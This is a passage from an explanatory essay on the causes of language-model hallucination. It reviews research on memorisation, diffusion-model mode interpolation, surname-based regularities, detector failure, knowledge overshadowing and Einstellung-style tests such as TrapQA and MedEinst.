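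An overfull language model doesn't necessarily fail the way a Hopfield network does. The Hopfield rule gives every pattern equal weight, however many there are, whereas gradient descent can fit some examples poorly and use the capacity for whatever lowers the loss most. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised until they were full, then memorised less and began to generalise as the data grew further. Some of the LoRA adapters behaved similarly when trained on the largest sets of random sequences. In the training time allowed, they learned the overall statistics of the random tokens, but did not learn any sequence well enough for it to count as learned.

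Losing a specific fact in this way can still lead to a false statement. If the model has no room for Velkov's birthplace, it may keep the rule that people with such names come from Russia. It would then be guessing from a real regularity, not blending stored records. Finding out whether overfull language models also blend records would take a separate experiment.

### Impossible images

Blends do occur in image generators, most of which are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to training images and train a network to estimate the originals. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

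In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 5,000 simple pictures with three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, and no picture had two of the same shape. About 5% of the pictures the model produced had repeated shapes. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, produced some hands with six or more fingers. The researchers attribute both errors to "mode interpolation", in which the model generates something between two clusters of real examples, where no real example could lie. In the pictures of shapes, the blending happened in the network's internal representation, between images with a square at the top and images with a square at the bottom.

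The researchers traced the cause in a simpler case, where the data were single numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. The ideal estimate jumps from one cluster to the next, but the network learned a gentle slope in place of each jump, so some of its outputs landed between clusters. These outputs became rarer with more training data, and stopped when the researchers replaced the network with the exact formula for the true distribution. This is closer to underfitting than to overfitting, because the network failed to capture the sharp gaps in the data.

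A model that perfectly fitted its training set would also have sharp jumps. Suppose the set contains only 0 and 1. Given a noisy value x, the estimate with the lowest training loss is the average of the two, with each training value xᵢ weighted in proportion to exp(−(x − xᵢ)²/2σ²), where σ is the amount of noise. For x = 0.4, the estimate is 0.40 when σ = 0.5, but 0.00005 when σ = 0.1. As the model removes the noise, its estimate moves to 0 or 1 and never stops between them.

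For the same reason, an optimal diffusion model can generate only its training data, a result *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) describes for small and simple datasets. Real models produce new images because they smooth over the jumps in the score function, which also makes them interpolate between clusters. In *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), an ordinary model produced 128 near-copies of training images in 1,000 samples. Extra smoothing cut this to as few as 4, and the samples then usually lay between several training images. Interpolating between real images can produce good new pictures, but it can also produce errors such as hands with six fingers.

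Whether a model produces false memories also depends on the amount of training data. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) describes a small diffusion model that reproduced its data when trained on two points and began to produce false memories at nine. With many points, its samples stayed close to the true distribution. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) treats such false memories as an early sign of generalisation, although researchers on Hopfield networks had long regarded them as a defect.

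A model that memorises its training set stops hallucinating but also stops producing anything new, whereas a model that had learned the true distribution could still produce new samples without hallucinating. A low hallucination rate could result from either. For this reason, *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) sorts the samples that aren't hallucinated into memorised and generalised ones, to check its remedy for side effects.

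### The memorised question, a variant and a new case

Suppose that a language model has memorised the sentence "Dimitar Velkov was born in Plovdiv". Whether this helps depends on the question.

| Question | Right answer | Likely effect of the memorised sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Dimitar Velkov born? | Plovdiv | Prevents a guess |
| Where was Dimitar Velkov, the chemist who loved cycling, born? | Plovdiv | Helps only if the extra words don't disrupt recall |
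| In a novel, Dimitar Velkov is born in Varna. Where is he born in the novel? | Varna | May lead to the answer "Plovdiv" |
| Where was Ivan Velkov, a stranger, born? | Not stated anywhere | Gives no real evidence, but may suggest Plovdiv |

Lamini's experiment tested questions like the first, where memorisation works if the memorised answer is true. Raunak's sentences with an added word resemble the second, because the right output had hardly changed but the model could no longer produce it. McKenna's random premises resemble the third, because the right answer changes but the model still gives the stored one. A model that fails on the second question should apply what it has stored more widely, and one that fails on the third should apply it less widely. Repeating the same sentence more often does not obviously help with either failure. Training on varied wordings might help with the second,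 and training on examples in which the document contradicts the stored fact might help with the third.

Even a model that has memorised its training data perfectly cannot recall a fact that was not in it. Li and colleagues give the example of a cheese dip called "Gouda Life" with a random product code. If the code appears only in the test set, they point out, no model could have learned it. A model that has memorised every other code in the catalogue has learned what a code looks like, so it can easily produce a convincing false one.

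## When do real regularities in the data produce false facts?

A made-up product code is almost certain to be wrong, because nothing about a cheese dip determines its code. Guesses based on surnames are right much more often, because they rest on real regularities, but they are still wrong for the exceptions.

The effect of these regularities is hard to study because nobody knows how strong each one is in web text. Wang and colleagues, whose paper is the source of the "kov" example, therefore trained models on data about invented people and chose how strong each regularity was.

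### Surnames that predict birthplaces

They generated profiles of 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They linked surnames to particular attribute values. With probability ρ, a person received the value linked to their surname. Otherwise, the value was drawn at random from all the possibilities. At ρ = 0, the surname gives no information about the attributes. At ρ = 0.9, with 100 possible cities, it predicts the right city 90.1% of the time.

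The researchers trained small models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on 10,000 of these people. Each person appeared in 50 differently worded descriptions, and the models trained on every description four times. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about 5,000 of the same people.

To test detection, the researchers took 2,000 people from the training data and invented strangers by changing their middle names. They asked the models where each person was born. Detectors had to separate answers about known people from answers about strangers, without access to the facts. Some detectors used the probabilities of the words in the answer. Others used the network's internal activity. One of these was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise hallucinations from that activity.

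Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Some detectors did well at ρ = 0, but their scores fell sharply as ρ rose, and at ρ = 0.9 most were no longer reliable. The models' answers about strangers also matched the surname's assigned city more often as ρ rose, which confirms that the models were using the surname.

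The same thing happened with SmolLM2-1.7B, which had already been trained on real text before the researchers trained it further on a mix of web pages and invented profiles. It also happened when the cue was the wording of the question. When one kind of question usually came in one fixed form, perplexity went from an almost perfect detector to a poor one.

This test counted an answer as a hallucination if the person was missing from the training data. These people don't exist, so they have no true birthplace. But if one had come from the same generator at ρ = 0.9, the surname would have predicted the right city about nine times in ten, and a model with 90% confidence in that city would be calibrated. The detectors relied on low confidence to identify hallucinations, but the model had good statistical grounds for high confidence. It had no information about the individual, and its confidence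 doesn't necessarily reveal that.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Developers also try to prevent hallucination by fine-tuning models to answer "I don't know" when they lack the facts. Wang and colleagues added such examples about people the models had never seen, then tested the models on 5,000 known people and 5,000 other unseen people. As ρ rose, the models answered "I don't know" less often about the unseen people and gave fewer correct answers about the known ones.

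Nearly all the lost accuracy came from the models answering "I don't know" about people they had studied, which they did often. They hardly ever gave a wrong answer about a known person. The training made them too cautious about people they knew, but they were still too willing to answer about strangers, as one would expect if they had trouble telling the two groups apart. When the surname already predicts the answer, a model gains less by storing a separate record for each person, and a question about a known Velkov looks much like a question about a new one.

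Training a model to refuse questions about one attribute also made it barely more likely to refuse questions about others. For example, a model that had learned to refuse questions about strangers' birthplaces would still invent their employers.

Larger models did no better in this experiment, but the comparison covered only models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. SmolLM2 is somewhat larger, but a single model can't show a trend. The leading commercial models are much larger than any of these and were trained on far more varied text, so the experiment can't settle whether scale eventually helps.

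### A theorem about confidence

Wang and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version of the problem. Each input x is a random point on a sphere, with a label of +1 or −1. Two correlated regions together cover about a fraction ρ of the sphere's surface. In one, the label is +1 with probability 0.99, and in the other it is −1 with probability 0.99. In the rest of the sphere, the noisy region, both labels are equally likely, so a model can reliably get a point's label right only by memorising it.

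The best prediction for an input is its average label, f*(x). This is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the first correlated region, −0.98 in the second and 0 in the noisy region. A model's output f(x) estimates this average, and its absolute value, |f(x)|, serves as the model's confidence. The detector flags an answer as a hallucination if this confidence is below a threshold τ.

The paper examines three versions of kernel regression, which predicts a label from the labels of similar training examples:

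| Version | Confidence on a training example in the noisy region | On a new input in the noisy region | On a new input in a correlated region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised, so it smooths out noise | Near 0 | Near 0 | About 0.98 |
| Counts only almost identical inputs as similar | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fits every label exactly but still generalises | 1 | Near 0 | About 0.98 |

The second version makes detection trivial, because the model is confident only about examples it has stored. But it is just a lookup table and has learned no regularities at all. The third version is a case of benign overfitting, and the main theorem is about it. With N training examples, the model's confidence on new inputs is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

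at least 0.98 − U in the correlated regions, and at most U in the noisy region

where U = C/(δN^α) for some positive constants C and α. As N grows, U shrinks to zero. Any fixed threshold below 0.98 will then let through the model's answers about unseen cases in the correlated regions.

The proof relies on the model generalising well. Suppose the average of (f(x) − f*(x))² over new inputs is 0.0001. The average distance between f and f* is then at most its square root, 0.01. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, implies that at most 10% of inputs have a distance of 0.1 or more. On the rest, the model's confidence is above 0.88 in the correlated regions and below 0.1 in the noisy region.

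In this setting, the confident errors come entirely from the regularity that the model has correctly learned, not from fitting the noise. The regularised model doesn't fit the noise, yet it is just as confident about new cases in the correlated regions. The third model has memorised thousands of coin tosses in the noisy region, but it is rightly unsure about new cases there.

These false answers are also rare, since the confident answers in the correlated regions are right 99% of the time. Errors from a weaker regularity would be easier to detect. If a rule is right 80% of the time, the best prediction is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a detector with a threshold of 0.9 would flag every answer based on the rule, including the four in five that are true. The theorem applies only to neural networks so wide that training them amounts to kernel regression, and this is at best a rough description of a real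 language model.

### Real questions and Wikipedia

To see whether the problem arises outside invented data, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer. Since nobody can set ρ for real facts, they estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia:

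J = (articles that mention both the question's and the answer's entities) / (articles that mention either)

They sorted the questions into five groups by J. In the groups with more co-occurrence, the models stated higher confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave the same answer in a larger share of the ten attempts. They could run the full set of detectors only on the two smaller models, whose weights are public. Every detector got worse as J increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest J.

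In one example, a model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The association co-occurs more strongly with "computer scientist" than the academy does (J of 0.0785 against 0.0099), and Wang and colleagues conclude that the model fell back on a general rule about computer scientists. However, the association also co-occurs more strongly with Adve's own name (0.0006 against 0.0002), so the model may instead have confused two facts about her.

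Co-occurrence is an imperfect stand-in for ρ because true facts produce it too. Paris and France appear together in many articles, and a model that answers "France" when asked where Paris is should be confident. Higher confidence at higher J may therefore only reflect that models answer more accurately about well-documented facts. The detector results are stronger evidence because a detector has to separate right answers from wrong ones within the same group. But the groups may differ in other ways. For example, the errors that remain on well-documented subjects could be subtler, like a mix-up between two societies, and therefore harder to detect.

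### Tracing a false answer to its trigger

A real prompt contains many cues, and it is often unclear which produced an error. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) propose finding these cues by looking for a subsequence, meaning some of the prompt's tokens in their original order, with gaps allowed.

For example, Olmo-7B, an open model, had to name a successful singer born in New York. After writing "El", it continued with "ton John". Elton John wasn't born in New York, but Elvis Crespo, who was, would have fitted. The cues "successful singer" and "El" outweighed the birthplace. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made the model even more likely to answer Elton John, because he wrote songs for the film.

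Sun and colleagues measure the association between a cue s and an answer o as

Ψ(o, s) = ln [ P(o appears in the output, given s in the input) / P(o appears in the output) ]

Suppose a model answers "Russia" to 4% of all questions about birthplaces, and to 80% of those with surnames like Velkov's. Then Ψ = ln(0.80/0.04), or about 3.0. If the cues in a prompt work independently, their associations add up, and the model gives a false answer when that answer's total is higher than the true one's, provided both are about equally common overall. This can only be a rough guide, because a second independent cue as strong as the surname would multiply 80% by another 20 and give a probability of 1,600%. Sun and colleagues offer the formula as an intuition, not a rigorous account.

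They also analyse how a simplified transformer learns associations. The push that training gives to an association is at most proportional to

(how often the cue appears) × |the model's average probability for the answer − its true frequency after that cue|

If a cue appears in one text in 1,000 and its probability is off by one percentage point, it can get as much correction as a cue that appears in one text in 100,000 and whose probability is completely wrong. Common associations therefore end up close to their true frequencies, while rare ones may stay badly wrong. So a model can learn the surname rule accurately long before it learns where one particular Velkov was born.

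To trace an error, their program makes 512 altered copies of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones. It counts how often the false answer still appears when a given subsequence is left unchanged, starting with single tokens and extending the most promising subsequences. The researchers then put the best subsequence in new contexts, such as random tokens or unrelated sentences, and check whether the error returns.

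When researchers used their method to choose which half of the original prompt's tokens to keep, Llama-70B repeated its false answer 46.5% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for the best competing method. For Olmo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper from its web address and instead described a famous paper about an algorithm called Adam. A handful of fragments from the address triggered the error. GPT-4o mentioned Adam again when the researchers put those fragments after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

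Olmo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could look for the source of these triggers. Among documents containing the trigger, they calculated the share that also contained the false answer, then compared that share with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. The correlation was 0.72, so one measure accounts for about half the variation in the other (0.72² = 0.52). This supports the idea that false answers reflect the training text, although removing the documents and retraining would be a better test of cause and effect.

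The method doesn't distinguish real regularities from chance correlations. If the only three people in the training data with the middle initial Q are all from Peru, every training document with that initial also mentions Peru, and the initial will look like a plausible source of the error. To find out whether the model had overfitted, one would have to count how often the initial and Peru occur together in text outside its training data.

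### Common facts that crowd out rare ones

The prompt about the singer contained the information needed to reject Elton John, unlike a question about an unknown Velkov. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied errors of this sort, in which a model ignores part of the question. When they asked Olmo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, it named Fei-Fei Li but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They call this knowledge overshadowing. If a question contains a dominant condition A and a weaker condition B, then

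p(answer | A and B) ≈ p(answer | A)

and the model combines pieces of true statements into a false one.

In their main experiments, they fine-tuned five models on artificial facts, with one kind of example outnumbering another by between 10 and 100 to 1. They then divided the rate at which a model gave the common answer to the rare question, where it was false, by the rate at which it gave that answer to the common question, where it was true. If these rates are 40% and 80%, the relative hallucination rate is 50%. For questions about where an event took place, it came to:

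| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 53.6% | 56.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-J-6B | 28.8% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 76.0% |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 32.6% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 67.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

The following year, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, proposed a formula for the relative rate R:

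R = α log(P/P₀)

Here P is the ratio of common to rare examples, and α and P₀ are constants. A formula of the same form, with other constants, applies to the size of the model and to the relative length of the shared text, which is the number of tokens in the prompt divided by the number that distinguish the rare case. For "A famous singer in North Korea is", this ratio is 7, because only "singer" distinguishes the prompt from one about a politician. One model answered this prompt with Kim Jong Un.

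Under a logarithmic law, each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of percentage points to the rate. The figures for Llama-2-7B fit this well. Its rate rose by 23.2 points between 10:1 and 100:1, or about 7 points per doubling, so the law predicts 60.4% at 25:1 and 67.4% at 50:1. The measured rates were 59.4% and 67.8%. The law must break down before the ratio reaches about 1,300:1, where the predicted rate would pass 100%.

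The researchers fitted the law to models they had trained from scratch on random tokens, then used it to predict the rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The average relative error was 8.0%, or four percentage points on a true rate of 50%. This is a good result for controlled data, but nobody can yet apply the law to a real corpus, because that would require counting every way of expressing the common and rare facts. Zhang and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

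The evidence on model size is weaker. The models in the table differ in design and earlier training as well as size, and Phi-2 had higher rates than the much larger GPT-J at three of the four ratios. The 2024 paper also compared five sizes of Pythia on random tokens. The average rate was 77.3% for the smallest and 82.1% for the largest, but at 100:1 the smallest had the higher rate, 95.8% against 92.7%. The 2025 experiments used models with up to 13 billion weights and at most 19.6 million training tokens, so the largest model had more than 600 weights per token. In ordinary pretraining, tokens far outnumber weights, so the effect of size may be quite different.

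Overshadowing looks more like underfitting than overfitting, because the model gets rare examples wrong even though they were in its training data with the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues describe it as over-generalisation, and one of their experiments supports this. When they raised weight decay, which normally reduces overfitting, hallucination increased. Fitting the training data more closely should have helped the models learn the rare facts.

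If a model does hold the rare fact, changing how it selects its words can bring the fact out. The remedy in the 2025 paper hides part of the prompt, such as "female", and scores each possible answer by

log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt with the part hidden)

Suppose Bengio's probability is 0.30 with "female" and 0.40 without it, and Li's is 0.10 with it and 0.02 without. Bengio scores −0.29 and Li scores 1.61, so the program picks Li even though Bengio has the higher probability. On the researchers' own test, this method raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 21.6% to 49.5%. It can only amplify information about the right answer that the model already contains. If the model has learned nothing about Dimitar Velkov, hiding his first name will hardly change the probabilities.

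### Larger networks and the exceptions to a rule

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used two sets of photographs to study what happens to the exceptions as networks grow. In Waterbirds, the network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. In CelebA, it must recognise blond hair, and most of the blond celebrities are women. The researchers recorded the average error rate and the error rate in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land or blond men.

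They also gave mistakes on rare groups extra weight in training, so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, the smallest network then had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new photographs. Networks large enough to fit all the training photographs had a lower average error, but their worst-group error was above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for the models that fitted all the training images.

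Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much the network has to memorise under each solution. Suppose that, of 3,000 photographs, 300 break the rule about backgrounds and 480 show a bird whose appearance is misleading. A large network can fit them all by relying on the background and memorising 300 exceptions, or by relying on the bird's appearance and memorising 480. Training favours the solution with smaller weights, which is usually the one with less to memorise, so the network relies on the background. If half the photographs broke the rule, relying on the background would mean memorising 1,500 exceptions, and relying on the bird's appearance would be easier.

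The same happened in their simulations when 90% of examples followed the rule. The largest models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. Larger models did better when the groups were equal in size or when the researchers removed the misleading feature. Giving the exceptions extra weight doesn't help a large network much, because the network can memorise them and reduce their loss to almost nothing.

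Discarding most of the common cases worked better. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of CelebA, its worst-group error was 15.1% and its average error was 11.1%. The small network trained on all the data had nearly the same average error, 11.3%, but a worst-group error of 25.6%.

This result does involve overfitting, at least if every group counts equally. The large networks made no errors on blond men in training but misclassified more than 60% of new ones, and a smaller network made fewer errors on new blond men. However, the large networks had a lower average error on new photographs in their natural proportions, so whether they overfitted depends on which new data are used to judge them.

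Increasing network size also did harm only when the researchers gave extra weight to the rare groups. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size, because even small networks gained by following the common rule. Language models normally train without this extra weighting, so the experiment doesn't imply that a larger language model will rely more on surnames.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) helps explain why ordinary training doesn't remove these cues. It proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a non-causal feature and its test loss. Using the feature can make predictions more accurate on new data from the same source, so a developer who chooses between models by their loss on held-out text may pick the one that relies more on surnames.

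### How overfitting could make the errors harder to detect

The surname rule holds for new people as well as for those in the training data, so learning it is not overfitting, though a model could still be too confident in it. At ρ = 0.9, a calibrated model should give a new person's most likely city a probability of about 90%, and the city of a person in the training data nearly 100% if it has memorised the fact. A detector that ranked answers by confidence could in principle use this difference to separate the two groups, but most of the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested could not separate them.

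Random differences between questions may have hidden the gap. Overfitting may also have closed it, as in the earlier linear model, which memorised the exceptions to an 80% rule and became 99% confident in the rule. The training setup favoured this kind of overfitting, since it repeated each person's facts roughly 200 times (50 descriptions, four times each) and used no weight decay.

One could check this by comparing the models' confidence about strangers with ρ. If their confidence is 99% when ρ is 0.9, then weight decay or fewer repetitions should lower it and make the detectors more useful. If it is 90%, reducing overfitting won't help, and a better answer would require more information about the person.

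## Why does a model follow a familiar pattern when the question has changed?

A question about where a stranger named Velkov was born doesn't contain enough information to answer it, but a model may also answer wrongly when a question contains everything it needs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which is good advice for most short trips, but the car has to be there to be washed.

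Inflexibility here means using a learned response even though the prompt contains decisive evidence against it. One way this can happen is overshadowing, in which a common fact crowds out a rare one.

### The Einstellung effect

Psychologists call a similar habit in people the Einstellung effect. In a classic experiment from 1942, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water using three jars. In one problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100, which people could reach by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, they were given jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is much quicker. People who had practised the long method tended to keep using it. Many then got stuck on a problem it couldn't solve, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target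 of 25, even though the answer was simply 28 − 3.

Luchins's subjects picked up their habit in a few minutes, while a language model develops its habits throughout training. But the test for both is similar: the researcher changes a familiar problem so that the usual method fails, and checks whether the solver still uses it. An arithmetic test with fresh numbers, like the one researchers used to look for benchmark contamination, doesn't test for this habit, because the usual method still gives the right answer.

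### Choosing between two scientists

Hu and colleagues built a set of such tests called TrapQA. The larger part, ScientistQA, has 2,925 questions. They picked pairs of scientists with very similar careers from 9,090 profiles based on Wikipedia. Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fitted both scientists in a pair and added one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that this physicist did not formulate special relativity.

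The models had to choose between the two names without using the web. In a second version, the prompt also included both scientists' profiles.

| Model | Thinking | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Errors when the model knew both facts | Errors when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 28.9% |
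| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High | 3.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 0% | 6.3% | 37.2% |

Error rates in the names-only version ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%, where guessing would give 50%. More thinking greatly reduced errors for Claude and DeepSeek and slightly reduced them for GPT, but Gemini made 19 more errors. With the profiles in the prompt, errors almost disappeared, so the models could compare two scientists well enough when they had the facts.

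### Did the models know the facts?

For the last two columns of the table, Hu and colleagues asked each model, in separate conversations, two yes-or-no questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. In the example, they would ask whether Einstein formulated special relativity and whether Fermi did. Depending on the model and setting, models answered both questions correctly for between 36% and 80% of their errors, and both wrongly for at most 5.5%.

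Hu and colleagues conclude that many errors come from failing to use facts the model has learned. This seems right, but the percentages need careful interpretation. Gemini has the highest ones, but it had learned both facts for about 97% of all questions, so most of its errors were likely to fall in that group. Missing facts still mattered, since Gemini's error rate was about ten times higher when it lacked at least one. For DeepSeek without thinking, however, having both facts lowered the error rate only from 41.3% to 34.5%.

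Some of the correct yes-or-no answers may also have been lucky. A model that knows one fact and guesses the other will get both right about half the time. With high thinking, Claude made 66 errors after getting both facts right and 107 after getting only one right. If all 107 involved a wrong guess about the other fact, we would expect about as many lucky guesses, which is enough to explain all 66. Gemini's figures in the same setting were 74 and 18, so luck can't explain most of its 74.

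When a model got only one of the two facts right, it erred more often if it had missed the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist than if it had missed the fact about the right scientist. This was true for every model and setting. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for example, erred 46% of the time in the first case and 32% in the second.

The models' stated confidence was not a reliable sign of a wrong answer. For Gemini with high thinking, average confidence was 99% when it was right and 93% when it was wrong. For DeepSeek without thinking, it was 85% in both cases.

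### Everyday questions

The other part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash. Hu and colleagues started from a database of words that people associate with one another. They used GPT to turn some of these associations into situations with two options, one tempting and one that met a practical requirement. For instance, a person might need to deliver a physical object, which rules out email.

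Gemini chose the wrong option in 3.6% of cases, GPT in 8.8%, Claude in 16.2% and DeepSeek without thinking in 36.4%. Gemini might have had an advantage on the questions about scientists because it wrote them, but it also did best on these questions, which GPT wrote.

All the information needed was in the prompt or was common knowledge, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for these errors than it was for the scientists. But Hu and colleagues report no results for the same situations without the tempting option, so some errors may be ordinary misreadings that would have happened anyway.

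### A theory that leaves out the evidence

Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error with a model of inference in two steps. A language model first picks out a "key", a feature of the prompt that suggests what the question is about, such as "50 metres". The key then brings up a "task", such as choosing how to travel a short distance. If z is the prompt, k a key and t a task, the probability of an answer y is

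P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z, k, t)

with the sum running over all pairs of keys and tasks. One pair leads to the right answer, and a more common pair, the shortcut, leads to the wrong one. Their main theorem is roughly

P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≥ (frequency of the shortcut pair / frequency of the correct pair) × (confidence of the shortcut / confidence of the correct path)

where the frequencies are those in the pretraining text. The theorem adds that the whole right-hand side is at least 1, so the model prefers the wrong answer.

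Both fractions are at least 1 by assumption. The first is so because Hu and colleagues define a shortcut as the more frequent pair, and the second because they assume that the shortcut leads to its answer at least as confidently as the correct path does. The important assumption, however, concerns a factor that the formula doesn't contain. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the shortcut after reading a prompt are

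(odds before reading it) × P(prompt | shortcut) / P(prompt | correct path)

Suppose the shortcut is 20 times as common in training, but this prompt is 100 times as likely when the correct path applies as when the shortcut does. The odds of the shortcut are then 20/100, or 0.2, so the correct path has a probability of 83%. Hu and colleagues instead assume that the prompt is equally likely under either path, which sets the last factor to 1. The odds then stay at 20 to 1, and the shortcut has a probability of 95%.

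Assuming that a model ignores the deciding evidence comes close to assuming the result. A second theorem adds little, since it shows only that a model that prefers the wrong answer must differ from an ideal predictor by at least a certain amount. If the model assigns a probability of 70% to the wrong answer and 30% to the right one, and the ideal predictor is certain of the right one, the distance between them is at least ½ × (0.4 + 1), or 0.7.

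Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail. They intend it for keys that rarely appeared together in training, so the model never learned which of them matters when both are present. "Car wash" and "50 metres" may well be such a pair. But the theory predicts errors only if we can identify such pairs in advance, and Hu and colleagues didn't count how often any pair occurred in the training text.

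Their own results show that a prompt can change how often a model follows the familiar pattern. Adding the two profiles cut DeepSeek's error rate from 37.2% to 3.4%, even though the training frequencies did not change. More thinking cut Claude's errors by about three quarters without any change to the model.

The researchers also tested whether models simply favour the more famous name. They measured fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61.3% of questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions. GPT-5.2 with high thinking had an error rate of 8.2% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% otherwise.

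Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must lie in narrower associations, such as those between a person and an award or a university. That is possible, but a more ordinary explanation also fits. Models have learned more about famous people, including what they did not do, and the more useful fact is the one that rules out the wrong scientist.

Every model failed the same ten questions in every setting. If the errors were independent, we would expect no such questions, so the errors must have a common cause. The models could share a shortcut, as the researchers suggest. The questions could also be faulty, because an incomplete profile might have led Gemini to write a "fact" that contradicts what the models correctly learned.

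### Diagnoses that should have changed

In medicine, a familiar set of symptoms can distract from a detail that points to another disease. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a test whose clinical scenarios exploit the Einstellung effect, the tendency to fixate on a familiar approach. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and models from the Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families did poorly compared with physicians. The models were also overconfident and prone to hallucination.

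A model may score low on unusual cases because those cases are hard. To address this, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, tested models on 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. One case in each pair is a control. The other, the trap, is nearly identical, but the researchers replaced the key evidence with evidence that points to a different disease. Their main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of pairs in which a model repeated the control's diagnosis for the trap, counting only pairs whose control it diagnosed correctly.

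The other columns here follow from the scores they report:

| Model | Controls diagnosed correctly | Of those: repeated the old diagnosis | Gave the new diagnosis | Gave some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29.4% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 27.1% |

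A trap rate of about 50% is weak evidence on its own, because a model choosing randomly between the two diseases would have the same rate. But that model would give the new diagnosis just as often as the old one. GPT-5 gave the old diagnosis almost twice as often as the new one, and Gemini gave it three times as often, even though the evidence had changed to favour the new one.

The choice of cases may exaggerate the effect. Chen and colleagues started from cases in which the probabilities of two diseases differed by no more than half a percentage point, so even the controls were difficult. They then counted only the controls that a model got right, which favoured cases where the model already tended to choose the old diagnosis. A model that always chose pneumonia over bronchitis would fail every trap in which pneumonia was the old diagnosis, even if nothing about the patient had misled it.

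The way the researchers checked the traps provides further evidence that models fail to use what they know. They kept a pair only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) agreed that the trap pointed to the new disease. So these models usually accepted the new diagnosis when someone proposed it, but seldom reached it themselves. Models, like people, find it easier to recognise a suggested answer than to come up with one. Four physicians reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs and found that 96.1% met the standards for clinical validity.

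Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 overlooked the changed evidence in more than 35% of its errors. In others, it mentioned the evidence but analysed it too little, or explained it away and kept its first idea.

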